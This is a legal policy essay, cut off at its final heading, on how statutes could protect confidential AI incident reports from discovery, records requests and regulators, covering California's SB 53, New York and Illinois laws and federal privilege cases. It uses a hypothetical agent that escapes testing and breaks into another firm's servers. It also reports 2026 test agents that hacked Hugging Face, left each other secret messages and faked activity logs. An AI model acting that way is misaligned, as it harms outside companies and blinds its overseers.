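# Legal protection for confidential AI incident reports: what a statute would need to say

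## Who can obtain an AI incident report, and what a law can do about it

In an AI incident report, a developer or anyone else tells a government body about a harmful or dangerous event involving an AI system. Some reports also cover near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. The subject became pressing in 2026, when several AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped test environments and broke into outside companies' systems. California and the European Union already require developers to report some incidents. The United States has no general federal duty to report incidents (Merken and Scarcella, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, 2026), though a bill before Congress would create one.

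Many people besides the receiving office have an interest in an AI incident report, and a developer deciding how frank to be has to consider all of them. Lawmakers who want frank reports usually make them "confidential", but that word can mean several different things in law, and some of them protect the developer much less than it might expect.

An invented case illustrates the differences. Developer A is testing an agent, which leaves its test environment, reaches the open internet and enters Company B's servers. Developer A finds out, investigates, and sends the government a report. The report contains the dates when the agent acted and when staff noticed, the computer logs, an engineer's analysis of why the safeguards failed, and a memo from A's lawyer about the firm's legal exposure. Developer A keeps a copy of everything.

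### Who may want the report

Company B wants to know what the agent did on its servers, and probably wants compensation. It can sue A and use discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel the other, and outsiders, to provide documents and testimony. Company B doesn't need to ask the government for the documents, because A has the same ones.

If A's shares trade publicly, its shareholders may also seek the report. Merken and Scarcella note that US securities rules require a public company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. A shareholder who suspects that A told the market too little, or too late, can sue and use discovery, or can invoke shareholders' right under company law to inspect some corporate records. The shareholder would naturally compare the dates in the report with A's public statements.

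A journalist has no lawsuit and so cannot use discovery to get a report. The journalist can instead file a public-records request, which is a demand that a government agency release a document it holds, under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) or a state equivalent. The request covers only the government's copy.

A consumer regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can serve A with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for documents, or ask the agency that received the report to share it. The FTC polices unfair and deceptive practices, so it would want to know whether A had advertised safeguards its engineers knew to be weak.

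A prosecutor can obtain the report through a grand jury, a panel of citizens that hears evidence in secret and can compel witnesses and documents. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that the main federal hacking statute, which requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, is hard to apply to an agent acting by itself. Merken and Scarcella describe the theory that prosecutors might try instead, that the company recklessly or knowingly allowed the misconduct. To prove either, a prosecutor has to show what A's staff understood before the event. The engineer's analysis of the cause is the valuable part of the report here, because a candid analysis is likely to record that understanding. In a precedent from aviation, prosecutors charged the maintenance company SabreTech after the ValuJet crash of 1996, partly on information from the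 federal safety investigation, as the chairman of a U.S. House of Representatives hearing later recounted.

Finally, a foreign government may want the report if Company B's servers or customers are on its territory. It can ask the American agency for a copy or demand one from Company A under its own law, and an American confidentiality clause does not bind it. Australia and the EU both pressed OpenAI for fuller or faster information in 2026.

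### Six legal tools

Legislators have six tools for dealing with these demands, and they can combine them. The table shows how each one would affect Developer A's report if used alone.

| Tool | What it does | What it closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-records exemption | Lets an agency refuse a public request for the document | The journalist's request | Discovery, subpoenas and the grand jury; often transfer to another agency |
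| Privilege | Lets A refuse to disclose certain communications or documents, even to a court | Discovery, subpoena and grand jury, for the privileged document | The underlying facts, which other records and witnesses can supply |
| Non-waiver clause | Preserves an existing privilege after A shows the document to the government | The argument that A gave up the privilege in its lawyer's memo by filing it | Dates, logs and anything else that never had a privilege |
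| Use restriction | Bars the report as evidence, or as a ground for enforcement, against A | Company B's use of the report at trial; the regulator's use as well, if the wording extends that far | Reading the report; proving the same facts from an independent source, meaning evidence that nobody derived from the report |
| Immunity for the conduct | Frees A from liability for the break-in itself | Company B's damages claim, and whatever penalties the law covers | Disclosure of the report; liability under foreign law |
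| Protection of the individual reporter | Forbids A to punish an employee who reports | Retaliation against the engineer | All of the routes to the report |

Developer A's memo from its lawyer is already privileged under ordinary law, but a firm can lose a privilege by showing the document to an outsider, and courts often treat a government agency as an outsider. Lawyers call this loss waiver. A non-waiver clause prevents waiver for the memo, but it doesn't protect the engineer's analysis unless the analysis was already privileged. If it wasn't, a legislature that wants to shield the analysis has to create a new privilege for it.

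How much a use restriction protects a report depends on its exact wording. Two old federal clauses, one on railroad accidents and one on truck and bus accidents, kept accident reports out of any "suit or action for damages". A clause in that form would stop Company B from putting A's report before a jury. On its face, it would not stop a prosecutor or a regulator seeking a penalty, since neither is suing for damages. Courts have sometimes admitted reports even under language that looks absolute. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois read a statute on federal crash-investigation reports as a complete bar to their use in *In Re Air Crash Disaster at Sioux City, Iowa* (1991), but it had to reject the reasoning of other courts that had admitted large portions of such reports under the same text.

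Immunity for the conduct goes much further than a use restriction because it removes Company B's claim altogether. Under a use restriction, B still has a claim and can prove it from its own server records. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, favors easier anonymous reporting and clearer liability rules, but warns against blanket immunity in exchange for certification against a standard.

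Other laws protect the individual employee who makes a report. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), California and Connecticut now forbid a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) to retaliate against an employee responsible for safety who reports a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior. In the example, A's engineer keeps the job, but A gains no protection.

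### What "confidential" has meant in court

The clearest warning for anyone drafting such a law is *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), in which the U.S. Supreme Court let the FTC compel a paper company to hand over its own file copies of reports it had sent to the Census Bureau. The FTC wanted the copies for an investigation into whether the company's acquisitions broke antitrust law. The Bureau's forms were marked "Confidential" and said nobcould use them for taxation, investigation or regulation. President Hoover had also told companies in a 1929 proclamation that they had nothing to fear from answering. Even the Solicitor General, who represents the government before the Court, had concluded on balance that the FTC could not compel the copies.

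The Court ordered the company to produce its copies of the reports. The company also owed $100 for each day it had defied the FTC's orders. The Court held that the secrecy clause in the Census Act restrained only the officials who received the reports and did not protect copies in the company's own files. Neither the printed assurance nor the proclamation could extend that protection. The Court compared the reports to tax returns, which the tax authority must keep confidential but which a taxpayer can be made to produce in discovery. It added that the FTC could have ordered the company to supply the same information again. Justice Black, dissenting with two colleagues, called this "picayunish haggling" over the government's word.

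Within a year, Congress adopted something like Black's view. In the summer of 1962, the House Committee on Post Office and Civil Service held hearings on bills to protect the copies that companies keep (*Confidentiality of Census Reports*, 1962). Congress overturned the decision by statute that year, according to Anderson and Seltzer's (2005) history of statistical confidentiality. So a legislature can close this gap, but the statute has to mention the copies. If it tells only the receiving agency to keep A's report confidential, a regulator can still ask A for its copy.

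Comair, an American airline, faced a similar problem in 2008. Its employees used the Aviation Safety Action Program, which lets pilots, mechanics and others report problems without giving their names and passes the information to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). After a Comair plane crashed at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006, people suing the airline asked for the reports. Comair relied on a federal statute that keeps such safety information from the public. The protection was fairly strong for a public-records exemption, because under the FAA's *Order 8000.82* it also binds any other government agency that receives the information from the FAA.

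The statute did not keep the reports from the plaintiffs. According to Holland & Knight's *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008), the district court reasoned that the statute concerned release to the general public, and that giving reports to litigants under a confidentiality order was not such a release. The implementing rules expressly allowed disclosure by court order and for criminal investigations. Comair argued that the program would "wither and die". The judge replied, in effect, that the airline should take that argument to the FAA or to Congress. Claims Journal (2008) reported that the FAA, Southwest Airlines and a pilots' union had all filed briefs warning of damage to the program. If a court read the statute this way in our example, Company B would get A's report and the journalist would not.

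### Why protect a report, and why not

Reporting systems can aim to learn how failures happen or to hold firms to account. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) looked at nine safety-critical industries and found that systems rarely achieve both, because the two aims call for opposite designs. A firm that expects a fine, for example, is unlikely to volunteer much information. Most of the disagreement over legal protection is about which aim should give way.

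The case for legal protection is that a candid incident report can be used against the company that wrote it. Such a report may lay out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time, Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, and this is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. A cautious firm can respond by writing less down. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites evidence from cyber insurance that firms bury forensic findings to avoid creating proof of negligence, and an essay at the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI failures, observes that the people best able to understand the failures are also the most reluctant to document them. Direct evidence that legal protection changes behavior is thinner. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of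 physicians said they would be more likely to file reports if the law shielded the reports from discovery, but the survey measured only stated intentions, and AI companies may respond differently. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that voluntary sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear penalties or liability, though the Forum's members, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, would benefit from the protection. Outside the industry, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that reporting may work better alongside safe harbors, meaning legal protection for those who meet set conditions. GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026) recommends piloting safe harbors, together with independent investigations of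 serious incidents.

The idea of protecting confidential incident reports comes from aviation and medicine. Since 1975, NASA, which does not regulate airlines, has collected more than two million reports on American aviation. NASA removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the FAA cannot use the reports for enforcement. But when American railroads got a similar program, only 23 of about 800 companies joined.

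One argument against protection is that people like Company B already have little evidence. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) explain in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* that a claimant cannot justify a demand for a developer's records without information that only those records contain. Courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of 24 disputes over the source code of TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA evidence. When a court did order disclosure of a comparable program's code, an audit found a design choice that could overstate the likelihood of guilt and that nobody could have seen from the published method. None of those disputes concerned an incident report, but Company B would face the same imbalance, because Developer A has the logs, the model and the people who understand them. Important new evidence also first emerged through discovery in the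 Comair litigation, according to *The Erosion of Secrecy in Air Disaster Litigation* (2023), an article by lawyers who represent crash victims and so have a stake in open files. Protection may also weaken deterrence. Wei and Heim cite a finding that mandatory reports of data breaches to state Attorneys General cut identity-theft complaints by about 10%, possibly because firms became more careful when someone with power over them was reading. How much Company B would lose depends heavily on what the statute covers. B can still work from the logs and the dates if the statute shields only the engineer's analysis, but if it shields those too, B may be unable to show even when the agent got in.

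## California, New York and Illinois: reports kept from public-records requests

Company B could probably get the dates, the logs and the engineer's analysis in a California state court. California's frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) (SB 53), lets officials refuse a journalist's request for an incident report but does very little else to protect it. New York and Illinois reused most of SB 53's wording in laws that take effect at the start of 2027, and those laws have the same gaps.

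### What California requires

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file reports.

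The report can be as short as a paragraph. On its reporting form, Cal OES must ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. It doesn't have to ask about the cause or when the developer discovered the incident, although the 15 days run from that discovery. Filing an amended report later is optional. Developer A could therefore comply without disclosing its engineer's analysis, which would put less of A's information at risk but also leave the state knowing less. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists getting sufficient information on serious incidents to the government among California's remaining tasks.

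Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Smaller frontier developers have to report incidents too, but SB 53 penalizes only large developers for violations, by up to $1 million each.

### The exemption, and where it stops

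Subdivision (f) of section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code exempts three kinds of document from the California Public Records Act: reports of critical safety incidents submitted to Cal OES, summaries of internal-use risk, and reports from employees responsible for safety. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page invites developers and the public to submit incident reports "confidentially", but SB 53 uses that word only for the internal-use summaries. A similar assurance printed on its forms did not help the paper company in the 1961 census case.

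Because the exemption covers reports submitted to Cal OES, it doesn't clearly cover a 24-hour warning that a developer gives to the police. A police department would need some other ground to refuse a records request for the warning.

Cal OES or the Attorney General may also send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but they can then send the report anyway, and SB 53 doesn't require the recipient to keep it confidential. CalMatters (2025) notes that lawmakers' copies may have redactions where companies assert trade secrets. But the Legislature answers records requests under a separate statute, the Legislative Open Records Act, as the First Amendment Coalition's *California Public Records Act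 Primer* explains, and federal agencies answer them under FOIA. Subdivision (f) doesn't exempt reports from either law, so a report sent to the Legislature or a federal agency could be kept secret only if those laws allowed it.

The California Constitution requires the Legislature to justify any new limit on public access to official documents. For SB 53, the Legislature found that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. It did not say that secrecy would make developers more candid, and that omission would weaken Developer A's best argument in court.

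### What SB 53 leaves out

SB 53 contains no privilege for incident reports, no bar on discovery, no non-waiver clause and no use restriction. It also provides that its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", which would include Company B's right to sue and to demand documents.

Developer A also cannot use the records exemption to block discovery. Government Code section 7920.200 provides that the Public Records Act does not affect litigants' rights under California's discovery laws, in civil or criminal cases.

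SB 53's lack of a use restriction matters most when the Attorney General reads the report, because only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under the law. Violations include failing to report on time, making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and failing to follow the developer's own published safety framework. An engineer's frank account of why the safeguards failed could be the best available evidence that the developer did not follow its framework. SB 53 does not stop the Attorney General from using the account to prove that violation, or in a case under another law.

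### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). This version repealed the earlier text and is much closer to California's law. Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three laws share a core template, and their confidentiality terms are similar.

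| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Cal OES | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours from having reason to believe that an incident occurred |
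| Exempt from the state's records law | Incident reports, internal-use risk summaries, employee reports | Incident reports and internal-use risk summaries | As in California, plus unredacted audit reports and audit papers |
| Who else may receive it | Legislature, Governor, federal government, state agencies | Other government bodies, at the office's discretion | Legislature, Governor, federal government, state agencies |
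| Trade secrets and security when sharing | Officials must "strongly consider" them | The office "may consider" them | Officials must "strongly consider" them |
| Maximum penalty, large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Privilege, discovery bar, non-waiver clause or use restriction | None | None | None |

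The 72-hour deadline makes the missing use restriction more serious. A developer writing three days after an incident often has only a first guess about the cause, and a plaintiff can quote that guess even if it turns out to be wrong. The deadline also starts when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so a dispute over late reporting would depend on what A's staff knew and when, which is evidence Company B would also want.

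Of the three states, Illinois separates reporting from enforcement the least, because the report goes directly to the official who can sue for penalties. New York's office decides whether to pass a report on, but it must consider sending it to the Attorney General. Under the reporting section as the New York State Senate publishes it, a report that the office sends to another government body stays exempt from the state's records law, which fixes a problem California left open. That exemption can't bind a federal agency, which would apply FOIA.

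General Business Law section 1429 also lets New York's office make rules that require more than the basic report, including information after an incident. A state that demands an engineer's analysis will probably use a power like this one. But the exemption covers incident reports submitted "pursuant to this section", meaning the reporting section, and the power to demand more comes from a different section. Before asking for any analysis, the office would be wise to settle in the rules, as far as it can, whether the exemption covers it.

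The Illinois exemption has a more obvious drafting problem. It covers employee reports "made under Section 30", but the provisions on employee reports are in Section 20, and Section 30 only explains how the Act relates to other laws. A court might well treat this as a mistake and read the exemption as covering Section 20 reports, but an employee deciding whether to report couldn't be sure of that.

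New York and Illinois both bar private lawsuits for violations of these acts. This gives Developer A only limited protection, because Company B would be suing over the break-in, not over a late report. Both states, like California, preserve rights and remedies under other law.

### The Hugging Face breach and the reporting threshold

The first well-known incident to test SB 53 led to no mandatory report. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in one of its internal cybersecurity tests had reached the internet and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. This account comes from *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), published by the San Francisco news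 site Mission Local.

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident explains why. Unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or a developer's loss of control of a model qualifies only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also qualifies, which SB 53 defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. A break-in at a software company that hurts nobody would fall far short of these thresholds.

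Another part of the definition requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to elicit such behavior and the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face breach comes closest to meeting these conditions. Mission Local reports that the research nonprofit METR found the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI had given the agents a hacking test, which is arguably not a test designed to elicit deception of OpenAI. But METR's report came out in late August, after Snow had testified, and someone would still have to judge whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Snow's conclusion is defensible, but other readings are possible.

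A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". In August, OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. The company also asked the state to cover conduct that could bypass another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A rule like that would probably cover Developer A's agent.

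The threshold affects confidentiality as well as the duty to report. Subdivision (f) exempts "a report of a critical safety incident". A developer can still choose to tell Cal OES about an event below the threshold, but the exemption may not cover that report. SB 53 encourages voluntary reports only of critical safety incidents involving models below the frontier. It does not encourage reports of near misses, or of smaller incidents involving frontier models.

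Cal OES could argue that the exemption covers any report a developer files in good faith through the official portal. A journalist seeking a voluntary report on an incident such as the Hugging Face breach could cite Snow's own testimony in response. Cal OES might refuse the request on another ground, but the developer can't count on that when deciding whether to report. So a developer has the clearest protection when reporting a disaster, which is likely to become public anyway, and the weakest when volunteering a near miss that nobody else knows about. New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, so the problem arises there too.

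### Developer A in a California court

Suppose Company B sues Developer A in a California state court, where the state's privilege rules apply (a federal court might apply different ones). B demands A's copies of the report, the logs, the engineer's analysis and the lawyer's memo. Nobody was hurt, so A's report was probably voluntary, but assume in A's favor that subdivision (f) covers it.

A litigant like B can obtain relevant, unprivileged information under the discovery rule restated in the Supreme Court of California's *Schnabel v. Superior Court* (1993). A's report on the break-in is obviously relevant, so A needs a privilege to withhold it. Evidence Code section 911 allows such a privilege only if a statute provides one. The Supreme Court of California has read that section as stopping judges from creating new privileges as a matter of policy, so A can't rely on the argument that a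 privilege for incident reports would be a good idea.

Evidence Code section 1040 may protect the reports through its privilege for "official information", meaning information that a public employee acquired in confidence while on duty and that is not already public. The privilege belongs to the public entity, here Cal OES, and only someone Cal OES authorizes can claim it. It is absolute if a federal or state statute forbids disclosure. SB 53 exempts reports from records requests but doesn't forbid disclosure, and it expressly lets officials share them. Cal OES would therefore have to rely on the weaker form of the privilege, under which a judge weighs the need for confidentiality against the need for disclosure in the interest of justice.

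Cal OES might win that argument over its own copy, partly because B could get the same report from A. That would not help A. Section 1040 also lets a public entity "prevent another from disclosing" official information, and A might ask Cal OES to use that power. But a court is unlikely to accept that A's own knowledge is official information, because A knew what its agent had done before any public employee did. If sending an account to the state made that knowledge official information, any company could keep inconvenient facts out of a lawsuit by reporting them in confidence.

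A's best argument rests on *Webb v. Standard Oil Co* (1957), a Supreme Court of California case. A couple sued an oil company after a badly installed gas supply burned down their home, and the company wanted their tax returns to see whether they had claimed a smaller loss there than in court. State law made it a crime for tax officials to disclose a return, with a few exceptions. The court held that the couple's own copies were privileged too, because the secrecy was meant to encourage full and truthful returns and would be useless if an opponent could demand the copies. It also protected their federal returns, since those would contain much the same information. Four years later the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about census reports, but a California court interpreting a California statute would look to *Webb*.

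A could likewise argue that there is little point in keeping the state's copy of an incident report from the public if Company B can obtain A's copy. A would probably lose, because SB 53 gives a court much less basis for finding a privilege than the tax law did. SB 53 does not make disclosure a crime, it allows broad sharing within government, and the Legislature justified the secrecy by public safety, not candor. Central District Insider's *Disclosure of tax returns in litigation* explains that even the tax-return privilege can give way to a stronger public policy declared by the Legislature. In *Schnabel*, the court upheld an order to produce a company's tax returns in a divorce case.

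The judge could still limit the disclosure. *Schnabel* describes how a judge can read sensitive records in private, order only part of them disclosed, and restrict what the other side may do with them. That case concerned the financial privacy of people who were not parties to the divorce, but A could ask for similar limits on technical details that might help an attacker. B would most likely receive the report, the logs and the engineer's analysis under an order limiting who could see them.

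The lawyer's memo would stay privileged if A had kept it out of the report. If A had attached it, B could argue that A had waived the privilege. A could hardly reply that the state had made it send legal advice, because SB 53 requires only a short statement.

Leaving the engineer's analysis out of the report would keep it from Cal OES and anyone Cal OES might share it with, but not from Company B. A developer worried mainly about lawsuits would have to prevent the analysis from being written, or have its lawyers direct the investigation and hope a court treated the result as privileged. California's exemption does nothing to discourage either choice.

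## A state confidentiality law in federal court

Suppose California went further than any of the three states has and gave incident reports a full privilege. Developer A could then withhold its own copies of the report and the engineer's analysis, and Cal OES could withhold the state's copy. In a California court, Company B would lose much of what it can get today. But B may be able to sue in federal court, where judges apply federal privilege law to federal claims and would often not recognize the state privilege.

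### Which law governs a privilege

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 501, the common law governs privilege in federal court. Federal judges have recognized privileges in past rulings and may recognize new ones "in the light of reason and experience". The Constitution, a federal statute or a rule made by the Supreme Court can override this common law. A state statute can do so only in a civil case, and only for a claim or defense "for which state law supplies the rule of decision", which roughly means one that state law creates.

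The committee notes in the United States Code's *Article V. Privileges* (2023) explain the split. The House committee saw no federal interest strong enough to override a state's policy on a claim the state had created, and it didn't want litigants to choose a court for its privilege rules. The Senate committee wanted federal privilege law to apply in criminal cases and in civil cases under federal law, because those cases enforce federal policy.

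Now suppose Company B sues in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California and makes two claims. One is under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, which lets some victims sue for their losses. The other is for negligence under California law.

If B sued only for negligence, the state privilege would protect A even in federal court, which can hear a state-law claim when the parties come from different states and enough money is at stake. For example, in a state-law insurance dispute, the Ninth Circuit (2019), which hears federal appeals from California and other western states, upheld an Arizona judge's decision to exclude documents covered by California's mediation privilege and a private agreement. If B sued only under the hacking statute, federal law would govern, and A would have to persuade the judge that federal common law protects incident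 reports.

But B has made both claims, and the engineer's analysis is relevant to both. It may show what A's staff knew about the agent's access, which matters to the hacking claim, and how carefully they had tested the safeguards, which matters to the negligence claim. Read literally, Rule 501 might make the analysis privileged for one claim but not the other. That would hardly help A, since B's lawyers can't forget what they have read. The Senate committee foresaw this problem and wanted the rule favoring admission to apply. Congress adopted the House's wording instead, so the committee's view isn't conclusive, but the courts have reached much the same result.

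In the Ninth Circuit case *Wilcox v. Arpaio* (2014), a county tried to use Arizona's mediation privilege to keep emails about a $975,000 settlement out of evidence. The court applied federal privilege law because the emails related to both federal and state claims. In a footnote, it left open which law governs evidence that relates only to a state claim. A could argue that state law governs such evidence, but most of an incident report would relate to both of B's claims.

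B might keep the benefit of federal law even after dropping the hacking claim. Sony sued HannStar, a maker of display panels, for price-fixing and for backing out of a $4.1 million settlement. Sony later dropped the price-fixing claims, leaving only a state-law contract claim, and the trial judge excluded the settlement emails under California's mediation privilege. The Ninth Circuit reversed 2–1 in *In re TFT-LCD (Flat Panel) Antitrust Litigation* (2016) because the mediation had concerned both federal and state claims. The dissenting judge would have considered only the claims still pending when Sony offered the emails as evidence. A could argue that an incident report is different because it isn't written to settle a lawsuit.

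A's better option is to have the hacking claim dismissed before discovery begins, which is realistic because the hacking statute fits an agent acting by itself poorly. If only the negligence claim survived, A could ask the judge to apply California's privilege. But the engineer has to decide how frank to be long before anyone knows what B will claim.

### What happened to the privilege for medical reviews

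*Peer Review Privilege in Federal Courts* (Presnell on Privileges, 2025) reports that every state has some form of privilege for medical peer review, in which doctors examine a colleague's work or a patient's death. The privilege is meant to allow candid discussion after something has gone wrong, the same purpose that A would cite. But federal courts have refused to apply the privilege in a series of cases under federal law.

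The case most like A's concerns Charles Agster, who died in August 2001, days after staff at the Maricopa County jail in Arizona put him in a restraint chair. The jail medical service's own policies and a national standard required it to review the death. It kept the review confidential and labeled it a "Critical Incident Report". Agster's parents sued under federal and state law and asked for the review, and the county invoked Arizona's peer-review privilege.

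In *Agster v. Maricopa County* (2005), the Ninth Circuit held that Arizona's privilege did not bind it, and noted that the county itself had moved the case out of state court. The judges could have created a federal privilege, but they declined for two reasons. A 1986 federal law on peer review gave reviewers immunity but did not make their reports privileged, and the court was reluctant to add a privilege that Congress had left out. The court also found that the public had a particular interest in how a jail treats its prisoners. The county warned that reviews would stop without a privilege, but the court thought that demands for accountability would keep them going. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to take the case, so the county had to hand over the review (Booth, 2005, *Federal court rules peer review report can be reviewed*).

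A judge could say the same of AI incident reports, since the law already requires some of them. That would be a weak answer to A's argument, because a law such as SB 53 can force a developer to file a report without ensuring that the report is frank.

*Agster* relied on the U.S. Supreme Court's *University of Pennsylvania v. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (1990), which concerned academic rather than medical files and involved no state privilege. Rosalie Tung, an associate professor, said the university had denied her tenure because of her race, sex and national origin. The commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, subpoenaed her file and those of five men. The university withheld colleagues' confidential evaluations, arguing that reviewers would be less candid if others might read them.

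The Court ruled unanimously against the university. Congress had given the commission access to any relevant evidence and had made no exception for peer review. The Court also feared that writers, publishers and law firms would ask for similar privileges. It reasoned that some reviewers might write less frankly without confidentiality, but others might support their judgments with specific examples. An AI developer would face the same skepticism and would need better evidence than a general prediction that engineers will write less.

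In the Fourth Circuit case *Virmani v. Novant Health Incorporated* (2001), the hospital had a stronger argument, because all fifty states recognized the privilege it wanted. Ashutosh Virmani, an obstetrician, had punctured a patient's artery during an operation. The hospital then reviewed 102 of his cases, found problems in 24 and eventually ended his right to practice there. He sued, claiming that the hospital disciplined doctors of Indian origin more harshly than others, and asked for its reviews of other physicians for comparison.

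The court said the states' agreement didn't help the hospital. At least some of the states had weighed candor against the needs of malpractice plaintiffs, and nothing showed that their legislatures had thought about discrimination. Virmani was also challenging the review itself, so its records were the best evidence of whether it had been fair. A malpractice plaintiff can often prove a case without the review, because the question is how the doctor treated the patient. The court applied federal privilege law to the whole case, including Virmani's state-law claims, as four other appeals courts had done.

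Developer A could use part of this reasoning. Company B is suing over a break-in rather than the report on it, so B is more like a malpractice plaintiff. But *Agster* also concerned the underlying event, and the parents still got the review. A might reply that the federal interest is weaker in a dispute between two companies than in a civil rights case. Many of the rulings refusing the privilege come from civil rights cases. Foley & Lardner's *Another Blow to Medical Staff Peer Review Privilege* (2007) describes one from the Eleventh Circuit. But the Seventh Circuit refused the privilege in an antitrust suit in 1981, so A could not count on the distinction.

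A's one other federal argument would be the privilege that some courts have recognized for "self-critical analysis", an organization's candid review of its own failings. In *Leon v. County of San Diego* (2001), a federal court in California said that this privilege does not cover routine safety reviews but has limited application to reviews after an accident, according to Prison Legal News' *CA Peer Review Records Not Privileged in Jail Death Suit*. The engineer's analysis is a review after an accident. But the county lost because it had said its records had nothing to do with the death in question, and the privilege is too uncertain for A to rely on wisely.

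A California appeals court upheld the peer-review privilege in the state's Evidence Code in a case about a prisoner's mental-health records, as Prison Legal News' *CA Prisoners Mental Health Records Exempt from Disclosure* reports. The same kind of record can therefore be secret in a California state court but open to the plaintiff in a federal court in California.

### Could the states build a federal privilege?

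State laws have helped create a federal privilege at least once. Mary Lu Redmond, an Illinois police officer, shot and killed a man in 1991 and then had about 50 counseling sessions with a social worker. The man's family sued under federal and state law and asked for the social worker's notes. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal common law protected the notes.

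All fifty states had some form of psychotherapist privilege, and the Court treated their agreement as evidence of "reason and experience". It also said that a state's promise of confidentiality would have little value to a patient who knew that a federal court would not honor it. The Court thought that refusing the privilege would produce little evidence, because patients who feared disclosure would not make damaging admissions. A could make the same arguments about an engineer's analysis.

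A would also have an argument that the hospitals lacked, because the draft evidence rules that the Supreme Court sent Congress in the early 1970s included a privilege for "required reports" but none for peer review. Congress replaced the draft's nine specific privileges with the open-ended Rule 501, but the Senate committee said this did not mean it disapproved of any of them. In *Jaffee*, the Court treated the psychotherapist privilege's inclusion in the draft as a point in favor of recognizing it. Hawaii adopted the draft rule on required reports word for word, according to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Rule 502 Commentary*. The rule lets a person who makes a legally required report refuse to disclose it, if the law requiring the report says so. On its face, that wording could include a state law.

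The draft rule would not have covered voluntary reports, though, so it would have left out most near misses. It also made exceptions for fraud in the report and failure to comply with the reporting law.

The larger obstacle is the lack of consensus among the states. Three have passed closely related reporting laws, and none of them created a privilege. A judge could infer that a privilege isn't necessary. Even a privilege in all fifty states might not be enough unless the legislatures had considered the kind of case before the court, as the hospital in *Virmani* found. A state that wants to influence federal judges should therefore explain in its statute why candor matters more than the evidence that victims and regulators would lose, an explanation missing from SB 53's findings.

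Justice Scalia, dissenting in *Jaffee*, argued that fifty state statutes were a reason for judges to leave the matter to legislatures. He also thought the majority had ignored that a privilege will cause some people with valid claims to lose. Company B could lose a valid claim this way.

Congress could also close off this path by accident if it passed a reporting law that kept incident reports from journalists but did not address lawsuits. A court could then reason, as the Ninth Circuit did in *Agster*, that Congress had considered confidentiality and chosen not to create a privilege.

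### Prosecutors, federal agencies and other states

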